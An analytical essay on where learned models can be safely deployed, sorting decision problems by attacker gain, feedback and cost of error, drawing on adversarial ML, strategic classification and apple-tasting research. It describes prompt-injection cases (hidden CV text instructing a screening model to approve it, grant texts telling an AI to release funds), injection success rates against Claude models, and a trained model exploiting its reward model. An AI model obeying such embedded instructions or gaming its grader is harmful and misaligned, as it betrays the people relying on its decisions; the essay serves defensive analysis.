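# Where machine learning can be safely deployed: sorting decision problems by attack, feedback and cost of error

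## Attackers, defenders and three questions about a decision problem

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. The result is called a learned model. Banks, hospitals, mail providers and phone makers use such models to make very large numbers of small decisions, some of which are much safer to hand over than others. The difference depends partly on the model's accuracy, but a good deal depends on the problem itself: whether anyone would profit from making the model err, how soon somebody notices an error, and how much damage an error does. Security researchers have studied the first of these questions since the 2000s under the name adversarial machine learning, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

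The same technique can be used to turn a user's speech into text on their phone and to approve or refuse card payments. In this example, both models learned from many past cases labeled with the right answers, and both are right 99 percent of the time. The speech model makes mistakes on accents, background noise and rare names, and the user sees most of them on the screen and fixes them. The payment model's mistakes may start out just as scattered, but somebody profits from every fraudulent payment it approves. A fraudster who finds a kind of payment that the model wrongly approves will send more of that kind, and the model's accuracy on incoming payments will soon fall below 99 percent.

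### How an attacker breaks a model

The 99 percent comes from a test on past cases and carries over to future cases only if they resemble the old ones. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls this the stationarity assumption, meaning that the training data and the later data come from the same distribution. Real data often drift even without an attacker, and an attacker breaks the assumption on purpose. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field, adds that the theoretical guarantee behind most learning algorithms concerns only the average error. A model can be badly wrong on some rare kind of input and still score close to 100 percent, because hardly any test case is of that kind. Those inputs stay rare in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for them.

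An attacker here is anyone who changes a model's input, lawfully or not, to get an output that serves them. Card thieves are attackers, and so are loan applicants who rearrange their accounts before applying, a case that economists study as strategic classification. The defender is whoever runs the model and bears, or answers for, the cost of its errors.

Attackers have three main methods.

- Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. A spammer disguises the words that a filter has learned to distrust. With images the change is often too slight for a person to see, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference work of the US standards institute NIST, point out.
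- Poisoning means altering the data from which a model learns. Barreno and colleagues cite a worst-case bound: if the defender wants an error rate of at most ε, an attacker who controls a share ε/(1+ε) of the training examples can in general prevent it. For a 10 percent error rate that share is about 9 percent, and for a 1 percent error rate it is about 1 percent, so the more accurate the model has to be, the less contamination it can stand.
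- Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, which the model then follows. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a language model score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The trick can work because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's data. David C thinks that developers may never fully close this hole.

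How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and can work out which alterations will succeed. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Many real cases fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and value white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary.

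The gap between having a model and merely querying it is narrower than it sounds. An attacker can train a substitute model and try out inputs on that before sending anything to the real target, and Papernot and colleagues report that this takes relatively little information, since inputs that fool one model often fool another. They also note that developers compress models to fit on phones, where a determined person may be able to take them apart. So of the two models above, the speech model is probably the more exposed, since it sits in the user's pocket while the bank keeps its payment model on its own servers. Nor is speech technically hard to attack: Vassilev and colleagues list audio systems among those that researchers have already fooled. The speech model is still the safer one to deploy, because a user who breaks it gets nothing out of it except garbled dictation. (If the phone also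 acted on commands that it overheard from other people, this would no longer hold.)

### Sorting the attacks

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes, and later work still builds on their scheme.

| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker alters the training data | Exploratory: the attacker leaves training alone and exploits errors that the model already makes |
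| Security violation | Integrity: harmful cases get through (false negatives) | Availability: the model blocks so many harmless cases that the system becomes unusable (false positives) |
| Specificity | Targeted: the attacker cares about one particular case | Indiscriminate: any case from a broad class will do |

Poisoning is causative and evasion is exploratory. The axes are independent, which gives eight kinds of attack, and the paper gives a spam example for each. A spammer can disguise a message to get it past the filter, or send harmless mail that resembles a coming campaign so that the filter, once retrained, lets the campaign through.

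An availability attack on a spam filter can help the attacker by making the filter block legitimate mail, because the user will probably switch it off and then see all the spam. The benefit is indirect, so these attacks are easy to overlook. In experiments on SpamBayes, an open spam filter, the researchers judged that misfiling 10 percent of legitimate mail was enough to make the filter useless, and a fairly small number of poisoned messages caused that much misfiling. They also imagine a merchant who wants a competitor's customers blocked as intruders, which would be a risk for payment systems too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) extended the second axis with privacy attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's answers to infer confidential information.

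The table's eight cells classify attacks. The same spam filter appears in all eight, so a designer cannot use the table to decide whether spam filtering is a good job for a learned model.

### What favours each side

Barreno and colleagues model the contest as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure, and the attacker then chooses how to produce the data on which the model has to perform, possibly knowing everything about the model. Moving after the defence is fixed is the attacker's biggest structural advantage, and Huang and colleagues add that serious adversaries are patient and adapt. The attacker also needs only one success, while the defender has to get every case right. Much of the attacker's work can also go unseen. For example, a bank doesn't see the attempts a fraudster makes at home against a substitute model.

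People who stop there tend to conclude that defence is hopeless, which seems too quick. The defender owns the system and has advantages of their own:

- They can limit attempts, for instance by locking a card after a few refusals.
- They can watch. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to hone an attack, so that failed attempts give early warning of it.
- They can retrain. The attacker moves last only within a single round, and Barreno and colleagues describe a defence made of several models, to which the defender adds a new one whenever some attack is getting through. The catch is that a model which keeps learning from fresh data also gives a poisoner a way in.
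- They can withhold the model, and some of the feedback as well. Mail providers suppress bounce messages and remote image loading, both of which tell a spammer that a message arrived. No one can remove every such channel, and a payment system can hardly avoid telling the customer whether the payment went through.
- They can check identities, so that one attacker cannot pose as a thousand customers.

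Defenders can also restrict what the model is allowed to do, whatever its output. All of these defenses have drawbacks. Barreno and colleagues expect that hardening a learning algorithm against the worst case will generally make it less effective on average. Attackers face tradeoffs too, since a sales pitch disguised heavily enough to pass the filter may no longer sell anything.

### What repeated attempts add up to

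How much the "one success" advantage is worth depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − q)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose the chance q that a single attempt succeeds is 1 percent. A hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. With 500 attempts the chance is over 99 percent. Even if q is cut to 0.1 percent, the attacker still has about a 39 percent chance of getting through in 500 attempts. A model that is right 99 percent of the time against an attacker is therefore a weak barrier if the attacker can keep trying.

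These numbers are plausible. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a prompt-injection contest in which teams tried to get past several detectors. Teams that got past a simple text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success. Against a second language model acting as judge, the average was 506. If the attempts had been independent, these averages would correspond to success rates of about 1.1 and 0.2 percent per attempt. The averages leave out teams that never got through, so they somewhat understate how hard the detectors were to beat, and the number of submissions varied enormously between teams.

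If attempts are capped at five, an attacker with a 1 percent chance on each has under a 5 percent chance of success. But an attacker with twenty false identities is back to a hundred attempts and a 63 percent chance, so a cap is only about as effective as the identity check behind it. Making many attempts also makes an attacker easier to detect. *LaCache* (2026), a design for safely reusing a language model's stored answers, applies the same formula to an attacker who plants several forged candidates. The attacker would need on the order of a hundred forgeries for an even chance of success, and ordinary monitoring of rates and duplicates is far more likely to notice that many. An attacker who practices on a substitute model avoids both the cap and the monitoring.

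The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are correlated. Suppose the 1 percent success rate is an average over a hundred targets, and attempts succeed 10 percent of the time against ten of them and never against the other ninety. After a hundred attempts on each target, the attacker has almost certainly broken all ten vulnerable targets. That is 10 percent of the total, while the formula predicts 63 percent.

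A similar pattern appears in tests of AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a mail account or a code editor. In July 2026, Anthropic reported prompt injection tests of its model Claude Opus 5 in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded. If attempts had succeeded independently at that rate, the attacker would have broken about 27 scenarios, but it broke 13. In a smaller test, in which the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.54 percent of attempts succeeded, all in one of 14 scenarios. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the attacker in the coding test had trained against earlier models, so one tuned to Opus 5 might do better. However, real attackers rarely get 200 tries at a scenario they know in advance.

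An older model shows the same flattening over more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38 percent within ten, close to the observed figure, but over 99 percent within a hundred. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the general reason. The chance that every attempt on a single target fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many targets falls much more slowly because the hardest targets come to dominate it.

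Correlation can hurt defenders as well as help them. If an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are better than the first, and the formula understates the defender's risk. Successes are also correlated. Anthropic warns that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so a defender with ten thousand customers on the same model may see it fail for all of them on the same afternoon.

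### Three questions

The arithmetic only bites if somebody bothers to make the hundred attempts, and the damage depends on how long a working attack goes on working and on what each success takes. That suggests three questions to ask of a decision problem before asking anything about the model:

1. Who gains from fooling it, and how much?
2. When does the defender see the errors, and does the defender see all of them?
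3. What does an error cost, and can anyone undo it?

Nobody gains from making phone dictation fail, and the user sees an error at once and can fix it with a few seconds of retyping. With payments, thieves gain cash if they fool the system. The bank may learn of an approved fraud only when the cardholder reads a statement, and it may never learn that it wrongly refused a customer, who may just leave. These errors can cost anything from a trivial amount to a large one, though the bank can sometimes recover the money.

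The answers to the three questions can also conflict. If the dictation model is used in a hospital, where doctors dictate drug doses into patients' records, there is still nothing to gain from fooling it, but a misheard dose may go unnoticed until a patient has taken it, when it is too late to undo. Whether this use is safer or more dangerous than the payment model depends on how much weight each question gets, and there is no agreed classification based on all three. Researchers in security, economics, safety engineering and AI alignment have each worked out part of one, mostly without replying to each other. David C says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any acceptable level of risk because, they say, it depends too much on the application.

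## The view that the gain from fooling the model decides

On one view, what people can gain by fooling the model matters more than feedback or the cost of error. When a model is used to allocate loans, school places or payments, the people being assessed have a reason to change its inputs, so its accuracy on past cases may not last. Someone who holds this view would ask who profits from a wrong answer, and how cheaply that person can change the input, before comparing any models, because a better model won't help much if anyone can change its inputs for a few dollars.

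*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates closely with how well the children do at school, so it should be useful to a model that selects pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the model uses this number can buy books that nobody reads. The number then stops predicting how well children will do. This is called gaming, which means changing an input to a decision without changing what the decision is meant to measure. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

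### A lender and an applicant

Hardt and colleagues turn this into a game between two players, whom they call Jury and Contestant.

1. Jury publishes a classifier f, a rule that gives every possible input either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. Contestant has true features x. Having seen the rule, Contestant may present different features y, at a cost c(x, y) that both players know.
3. Jury's payoff is the probability that the verdict on y is the right verdict for x. Accuracy therefore depends on the unaltered features, which Jury never gets to see.

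Contestant's payoff is the verdict minus the cost of altering the features. Moving from rejection to acceptance raises the verdict from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so Contestant alters the features only if some version that would be accepted costs less than 2. If the cost is exactly 2, the net gain is zero, and the model assumes that Contestant leaves the features unchanged. Both players benefit when a good student gets a place. Some earlier work on adversarial learning instead treated every gain for one side as a loss for the other, which suits spam better than school admissions.

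For example, say a lender wants to lend to people with a credit score of 600 or more and publishes that cut-off. A loan is worth $500 to an applicant, and each faked point costs $10. An applicant will then fake anything up to 50 points, and everyone with a true score above 550 gets a loan. (At exactly 550 the faking would cost the full $500, so that applicant doesn't bother.)

The lender can anticipate this and publish a cut-off of 650 instead. Only people with true scores above 600 can afford to reach it, so the effective cut-off is back where the lender wanted it. The exception is an applicant at exactly 600, who would again have to spend the full $500. If scores are whole numbers, a cut-off of 649 fixes that.

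The higher cut-off hurts creditworthy applicants between 600 and 650. An applicant with a true 620 has to spend $300 on faking 30 points to get a loan the lender wanted to give them. If scores in this range are evenly spread, the average applicant in it spends about $250, half of what the loan is worth. Applicants who fake points now need a true score of at least 600, as the lender intended, but everyone else needs 650, so an applicant with a 620 who won't fake or doesn't know how is refused.

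Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone games whenever it pays. If only some people do, the higher cut-off may not even reduce the number of errors. Take 100 applicants with true scores between 550 and 600 and another 100 between 600 and 650, evenly spread:

| Share who game | Wrong approvals at a cut-off of 600 | Wrong refusals at a cut-off of 650 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 70 | 30 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 50 |
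| 30 percent | 30 | 70 |

With these numbers, raising the cut-off is worthwhile only if more than half of the applicants near it are gaming the model. The lender has to know both how common gaming is and which of the two errors does more harm.

An applicant can profitably raise their score by up to the gain divided by the cost per point, which here is $500/$10, or 50 points. If the loan were worth $3,000 at the same cost per point, applicants could raise their scores by 300 points, and the score would hardly separate good borrowers from bad ones. I think the view's best argument for putting gain first is that a lender can estimate this ratio before training a model.

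### What the theorem guarantees

The central result of Hardt and colleagues covers costs that they call separable, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case c₁ and c₂ are the same function. Each state then has a price that doesn't depend on how a person reached it. Moving to a more expensive state costs the difference, and moving to a cheaper one is free. In the credit score example, the price is $10 times the score. Similarly, a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. For a spammer the price is lost revenue, because a message that spreads malware is worth much less to its sender without the malware link.

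Separable costs make Jury's problem much easier. Contestant always chooses the accepted state with the lowest cost, so only that cost affects who gets in. Jury therefore loses nothing by using a simple cut-off on cost. The algorithm tries possible cut-offs on labelled past cases, works out who would get in after gaming, and keeps the cut-off with the fewest errors. A cut-off on cost ignores inputs that cost nothing to change. If a lender also asks for a written statement of purpose, its wording may have predicted repayment very well in the old data, but once the rule is public every applicant will submit whichever wording gets accepted.

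According to the theorem, with enough labelled examples Jury will very probably get within any chosen margin of the strategic maximum, the best accuracy any published rule could reach against applicants who game it. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the margin shrinks. The algorithm stays fast even if the true rule is computationally hard to learn, because gaming blurs the fine detail that makes it hard.

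But the strategic maximum can be low. If faking takes no effort or money, every applicant can present the same perfect file, and the lender can only accept all of them or none. If 60 percent of them are good borrowers, the strategic maximum is 60 percent, and the theorem guarantees roughly the accuracy the lender would get by approving everyone without a model.

The guarantee also weakens when costs are not separable. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, even ones that behave like ordinary distances, getting very close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. In the intermediate case, where the cost is the minimum of several separable costs, as when an applicant can choose among several ways of faking, the algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of ways.

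They also tried the method on data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming, and even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was somewhat off. That is encouraging, since no defender will know these costs exactly. However, the spammers' responses came from a model of their costs and not from watching real spammers adapt. (A field experiment in Kenya, which comes up later, went further and measured gaming by real people.)

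### When a better score means a better borrower

One objection is that people often respond to a classifier by improving. An applicant with a score of 570 who pays off a debt may reach 600 and also become more likely to repay. Hardt and colleagues judge accuracy on the original features, so this loan would count as an error in their model, even though the lender should be glad to make it. A cut-off of 650, meant to keep out people who fake, would also require this applicant to gain another 50 points. Similarly, parents who buy books to influence a school's classifier may only be gaming it, but reading those books to their children may help the children do better.

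I think the objection is correct within the model, but most of the view still holds, because people will tend to choose whichever route is cheaper. Suppose faking 30 points costs the applicant $300, while earning them by paying off the debt takes $900 worth of sacrifice but saves $700 in interest. The net cost of improving is then $200, so the applicant improves. If the saving is only $400, the net cost is $500, and the applicant fakes the points. The defender therefore has to compare the cost of faking with both the prize and the net cost of improving.

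That comparison also suggests that a school could replace the number of books with a reading test, which is hard to pass without learning to read. Students can prepare just to pass the test, but even that usually involves some reading.

The defender can't tell the two groups apart when making the decision. An applicant who faked a score of 600 and one who earned it present the same file, and the lender learns which is which only when one of them stops paying.

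### The rules of the game

In the lending example, every change has a cost. Security researchers more often specify which changes an attacker can make at all. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complain that many of these researchers chose the wrong changes. Most papers on defending image classifiers assumed an attacker who receives an image and may alter it only slightly, often too slightly for anyone to notice. Gilmer and colleagues found no specific security concern behind this setup. They ask researchers to state whether the attacker needs one particular error or any error, what the attacker knows and may change, and who moves first.

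They sort the permitted changes into five kinds.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that no human can tell | The usual assumption in papers on image defences |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks or sounds genuine to a human | A command to a voice assistant hidden in an advertisement |
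| Any input that carries a certain payload | Malware, which still has to work |
| Anything at all | A command to a voice assistant when nobody is listening |

The defence a model needs depends on the limits the attacker works under. In the boxing match example, a pirate has to get a pay-per-view stream past a model that looks for copyrighted material. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a filmed television screen, so a defence against invisible changes would not stop the pirate. With the voice assistant, what an attacker can get away with depends on whether someone who might get suspicious is in the room. In lending, a clerk who reads the files could likewise make faking harder, even if the clerk never overrules the model.

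The defender has an advantage when the attacker has to commit to a method first, because the attacker's inputs will then have a recognisable pattern and the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that many published detectors relied on this advantage without saying so, and that other researchers broke them by designing attacks specifically against them. The lender in the example is in the weaker position because it has to publish first and the applicants respond.

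Gilmer and colleagues also point out that an attacker may have an easier way to the prize than making the model err, such as bribing someone at the bank, which a stronger model would not prevent. They add that people can be fooled too, for instance by disguises and camouflage, so a large gain attracts gaming whether a model or a loan officer decides. They still think learned models deserve separate study, because these can fail in ways that people would not expect from past human mistakes or from a test on held-out data.

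### Models that play and models that set the rules

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, reaches a similar view in a field where programs hold money and pay it out automatically. In *Prospects and Challenges of Crypto+AI Applications* (2024), he distinguishes four roles a model can have in such a system.

- As a player, the model acts inside a mechanism whose rewards ultimately come from people. Trading bots have done this for about a decade, and Buterin expects models to bet in prediction markets too small to interest human traders. He considers this the most workable role.
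- As an interface, the model explains to a user what a transaction will do and warns of scams. Buterin sees great potential here but also real danger, because scammers can run the same assistant at home and refine a scam until no warning appears. He would combine the model with a conventional interface.
- As part of the rules, the model itself decides who gets what, for example as an "AI judge" that settles a dispute over a contract. This is the role where, in words that Blockhead (2024) quotes, "we need to tread the most carefully".
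- As the objective, the model is what the whole system exists to build, for instance an AI trained without exposing anyone's private data. Buterin treats this as a long-term project, and it doesn't fit neatly on the same scale of risk.

Using a model as a player differs from using it as a rule mostly in who loses when the model errs. When someone fools a trading bot, its owner loses a stake, and other traders can profit by correcting the mistake. But if the fooled model sets the rules, the system pays out on the wrong answer. Buterin gives the example of a prediction market or a currency that relies on a model for its facts, where a large amount of money could vanish at once if anyone found a way to attack the model. He argues from how such systems work and gives no count of actual losses.

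The same two roles appear when developers use one model to help train another. A helper model trained on human ratings may score the main model's answers. The helper then sets the rules, and training pushes the main model towards answers that score well, including those the helper wrongly scores highly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates training methods by how far the main model would have both the ability and the incentive to exploit its helper. It rates learning from human feedback as high risk and imitating human examples as low to medium risk. The paper describes these ratings as subjective, but they follow the same logic as the lending example, with a training process in place of the applicant.

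In September 2025 Buterin applied the argument to grants. ForkLog reported that he warned against letting an AI allocate funding, because applicants would put instructions to hand over the money in any text the model might read. This is the same prompt injection as in the CV example, but the applicant has more to gain, and a project that wants funding controls much of the text that describes it.

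His alternative is to make the models players again. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a scheme he inspired, which divides donations among open-source software projects. Bots, models and traders bet on how valuable a jury would find each project, and the market's estimates determine the shares. A hidden instruction that fools one bot then mainly gives the others an opportunity to bet against that bot. I don't think this removes the incentive to manipulate the shares, though. If a project can gain $10,000 in donations by bidding up its own price, it can afford to lose $4,000 on those bets. Whether it succeeds depends on how much money other traders will bet against it and whether they trust the jury to prove them right.

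### Keeping the rule secret

This assumes that the attacker knows the rule, but the defender doesn't have to publish it. Credit scoring companies already keep their methods secret, partly to prevent gaming. An applicant who doesn't know whether the cut-off is 600 or 650 may waste money faking too few points or give up on faking.

Hardt and colleagues reply that rules leak, that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions, and that the law sometimes requires openness. For example, if the rule is a single secret cut-off among 512 possible scores, each yes or no can halve the range, so nine well-chosen applications are enough to find it. A model with many inputs takes longer to work out. Hardt and colleagues still accept that their analysis may show secrecy to be necessary in some cases.

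Secrecy is also hard to combine with other defences. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026), a theoretical preprint, considers a fraud filter that may send 30 percent of payments to review instead of approving or rejecting them. If a fraudster already knows the cut-off for approval, it is best to review payments close to it, so that the fraudster can't get a borderline payment approved. But a fraudster who is still looking for the cut-off then learns from every review that it is near. Random reviews don't reveal this, but they leave the filter to approve or reject 70 percent of borderline payments.

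In the worst case, the number of probes needed to reconstruct the rule to within an error ε grows like 1/ε with random reviews, but only like log(1/ε) with reviews near the line. For an error of 1 percent, those terms are roughly 100 and 7, each multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the model. The gap disappears for some simple models, including a single cut-off, where plain verdicts already allow the halving trick. Explanations can reveal even more than reviews. In Gaikwad's tests on seven tasks, an attacker who also learned the nearest input that would have changed the verdict needed up to 200 times fewer queries than an earlier method that used verdicts alone. A lender reveals this kind of information by telling refused applicants what score they would have needed.

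Buterin presents the problem as a dilemma. If a model that sets the rules is closed, users can't check it and have to trust whoever runs it. If it is open, attackers can download it, perfect an attack in private and then use it on the live system. Cryptography can in principle hide a model while proving that it ran correctly, but this takes a lot of computation, and attacks developed on a substitute model still work. He thinks the defender would also have to limit who can query the model and how often, and to hide the training data, which makes poisoning harder to notice.

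Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to verify that they are human, comes closest to this in Buterin's account. Its model accepts only images signed by one of the project's own cameras, so nobody can send it arbitrary files. Buterin still doesn't regard this as a guarantee, because researchers have fooled face recognition with patches and jewellery worn in front of the camera. For social media, he proposes a compromise in which a site commits to its ranking model now and publishes it after, say, a year. Users could then check the model for fairness, while attackers would be studying an outdated version.

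Query limits, like caps on attempts, depend on identity checks. Gaikwad cites Anthropic's February 2026 report that three competing laboratories had sent about 16 million queries to its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 queries per account. The laboratories were copying the models' abilities, not gaming a decision, but someone looking for a secret cut-off could also spread queries across many accounts.

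Secrecy seems to work by making an attack take more effort, which is worthwhile on this view, and it works best where the defender controls how inputs reach the model. It becomes less effective with use, since an attacker learns a little about the rule from every verdict. How long it remains useful depends largely on whether the defender notices the probing.

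## The view that feedback decides

On a second view, a defender's ability to notice and repair problems matters more than how much an attacker stands to gain. A model may make mistakes, and people may even attack it, as long as the defender sees the errors and corrects them before they add up. For example, a bank that notices someone probing its payment model can lock the accounts involved or change the rule. Spam filters have faced paid attackers for decades, and people still use email. Someone who holds this view would first ask how the defender learns of a wrong answer and how long that takes.

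A rough estimate of the damage multiplies four numbers:

loss before correction = attempts per day × success rate × loss per success × days to the fix.

The figures below are illustrative. Each spam message that gets through wastes a tenth of a cent of somebody's time, and the mail provider fixes the filter within a day. The thefts are large transfers, which the bank discovers only when a customer reads a monthly statement.

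| Case | Attempts per day | Success rate | Loss per success | Days to the fix | Loss before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1,000,000 | 1 percent | $0.001 | 1 | $10 |
| Large payments | 100 | 1 percent | $50,000 | 30 | $1.5 million |
| Large payments with daily checks | 100 | 1 percent | $50,000 | 1 | $50,000 |

All three models stop 99 percent of attacks. The last row is the best argument for the view. The bank has the same model and the same thieves as before, but it phones its customers every evening and loses 97 percent less money. To get the same result from a better model, it would have to cut the share of attacks that succeed from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent.

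But however quickly the bank makes repairs, it can't get its loss much below $50,000, because the first theft alone costs that much. The formula also holds the rate of attacks constant, while a thief who finds a hole will use it again and may tell others. If successful thefts start at one a day and double daily, the bank suffers 1,023 in ten days instead of 10, and each extra day of delay costs it more than the day before.

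### Four properties of feedback

Delay is the easiest property of feedback to see. A phone user spots a garbled word within a second, while a mortgage lender may wait years before a borrower defaults.

Coverage is the share of errors that are eventually discovered. Suppose only one theft victim in ten complains to the bank. With one theft a day, the first one that leads to a complaint is on average the tenth, and the complaint arrives a month later, so the bank loses about $2 million instead of $1.5 million. The difference is surprisingly small because the same flaw keeps producing errors until somebody reports one, so random gaps in coverage mostly just delay discovery. Systematic gaps are much worse. If the bank never hears from customers whose payments it wrongly refused, waiting will not reveal the problem.

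Feedback can also be noisy. A sound borrower may lose a job and default, or a user may report a newsletter as spam after forgetting they signed up for it. Noise averages out only over many cases. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of two coins, one that lands heads 49 percent of the time and one that lands heads 51 percent of the time, which take thousands of flips to tell apart. A lender who makes ten loans a month would need decades to collect that many outcomes.

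Finally, someone may manipulate the feedback. A spammer with a thousand mail accounts can mark their own messages as legitimate, and a fraudulent borrower can pay the first six instalments to look reliable. Both are poisoning the data used to correct the model, and more data doesn't help if the attacker supplies it. Faster correction can make the problem worse, since a filter that retrains every hour on user reports gives the attacker an hourly chance to steer it.

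### From no feedback to direct verification

Zhao, a software engineering researcher at Queen's University in Canada, sorts learning problems into five levels by the feedback they offer. Zhao argues that this feedback, rather than model size or choice of algorithm, limits how well a model can learn a task.

| Level | Feedback | What the learner faces | Zhao's examples | Result of scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
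| 0 | None | Rival hypotheses produce identical observations | The halting problem; a metric that people game completely | Impossible |
| 1 | Adversarial | The target moves in response to what the model learns | Gaming a ranking algorithm | Unstable |
| 2 | Noisy | Each observation is unreliable, but the average is informative | Image classification; spam detection | Depends on data |
| 3 | Indirect | Evidence can refute a wrong hypothesis but never confirm a right one | Program testing | Improves without confirmation |
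| 4 | Direct | A procedure can check every output at once and with certainty | Compilation; checking formal proofs | Predictable |

(The halting problem asks for a procedure that decides, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that none exists.)

Zhao argues that anyone can classify a task by asking four questions before training a model. Could any interaction with the world distinguish the rival hypotheses? Do the data change in response to the model? Does evidence arrive both for and against a hypothesis? And can someone check every output immediately and with certainty?

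The argument starts from the observation that learned models have improved at code more steadily than at most things, even though a single wrong character can break a program. Zhao argues that this strictness helps. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, rejects invalid code and often identifies the line and the kind of mistake. The parts of a program also keep much of their meaning when a programmer moves them elsewhere, so what a model learns from one project carries over to others. Existing programs also provide the right continuation at every step of a model's training.

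In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives a reward. It learns far less from the same material if the reward is only a pass or a fail for the whole program, which is one bit of information and doesn't show what went wrong. Reinforcement learning has nevertheless produced some very good coding models, such as DeepSeek-R1. Zhao replies that these systems start with a model already trained on existing text and code, and then rely on compilers and tests for their rewards. Zhao also doesn't accept that code is easy merely because there is so much of it, since there is even more ordinary text. The paper supports the ordering with theory and examples, and offers it as a prediction. The framework would be wrong if tasks at the lower-numbered levels scaled more predictably than tasks at the higher-numbered ones.

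Level 4 covers less of deployment than it seems to. A compiler can verify that a program compiles, but not that it does what the customer wanted. Tests come closer, but Zhao puts them at level 3 because they can show that a program is wrong but never that it is right. Code with a security hole can compile and pass every test, and its owner may not learn of the hole until someone exploits it.

The entry for spam detection is odder. Zhao lists it as merely noisy, next to image classification, whereas security researchers have used spam as a standard example of an adversarial problem since the 2000s. Zhao's own second test seems to support them. In the paper's notation, a task is adversarial when

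D(t+1) = E(h(t)),

which means that the data at the next step depend on the model's current hypothesis. Spammers who reword their messages to get past this week's filter fit that definition exactly. The two placements are compatible if they describe different tasks. Sorting a fixed archive of old mail is a noisy problem, because the archive doesn't react. Running a filter on live mail is an adversarial one. A designer who went by the table alone would respond to a falling catch rate by collecting more data, when the spammers had already moved on.

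Zhao says that every level of the hierarchy describes the cases found in real data, not the worst possible cases. Even the halting problem is manageable for such cases. In a 2025 software competition, automated tools determined whether each of the 2,057 benchmark programs would halt. An attacker, however, deliberately picks unusual cases.

Rapid feedback also can't help where no better rule exists. If faking is free and every loan applicant can submit the same perfect file, the lender will soon see the defaults, but retraining won't separate the good borrowers from the bad ones. The lender can learn only that it should stop relying on the model. The view that gain decides is more convincing in this case.

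### When the defender checks only one of the two answers

Users see the spam that a filter delivers by mistake and can report it, but they usually don't check the hidden messages for real ones. Similarly, a lender learns whether the borrowers it approves repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Statisticians and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

The theoretical version is called apple tasting, because you find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, model it as a repeated game. In each round an adversary presents a case, and the learner answers 0 or 1. The learner finds out the right answer only after answering 1. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, whether or not the learner finds out.

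An example shows what the missing feedback costs. A lender expects 10,000 applicants from many small groups, and knows that everyone in at most one group will repay while everyone else will default. If it could learn the truth about every applicant, it would refuse everybody until a good one turned up, and would make one mistake in total. With feedback only on approved loans, it has to lend to somebody in a group to find out about that group. The timing of these test loans involves a tradeoff:

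| Refusals in a group before a test loan | Most bad test loans | Most good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 909 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1,000 |

The middle row has the lowest total, about 200, and 100 is the square root of 10,000. A similar pattern holds much more widely. If one of the possible rules is always right, an ideal learner with full feedback makes at most L mistakes, however long the game lasts, where L is the Littlestone dimension of the set of possible rules. With apple-tasting feedback, the mistakes of a learner that may randomise grow at most in proportion to √(LT) over T rounds. For a learner that follows a fixed procedure, Chase and Mehalel prove a limit proportional to √(LT log T) and show that no such learner can do better for some sets of rules.

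This is fairly good news for the defender. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the share of wrong answers still falls towards zero, and in this setting the learner can eventually learn anything that it could learn with full feedback. However, it has to keep accepting some cases that it would otherwise refuse, in order to get feedback on them.

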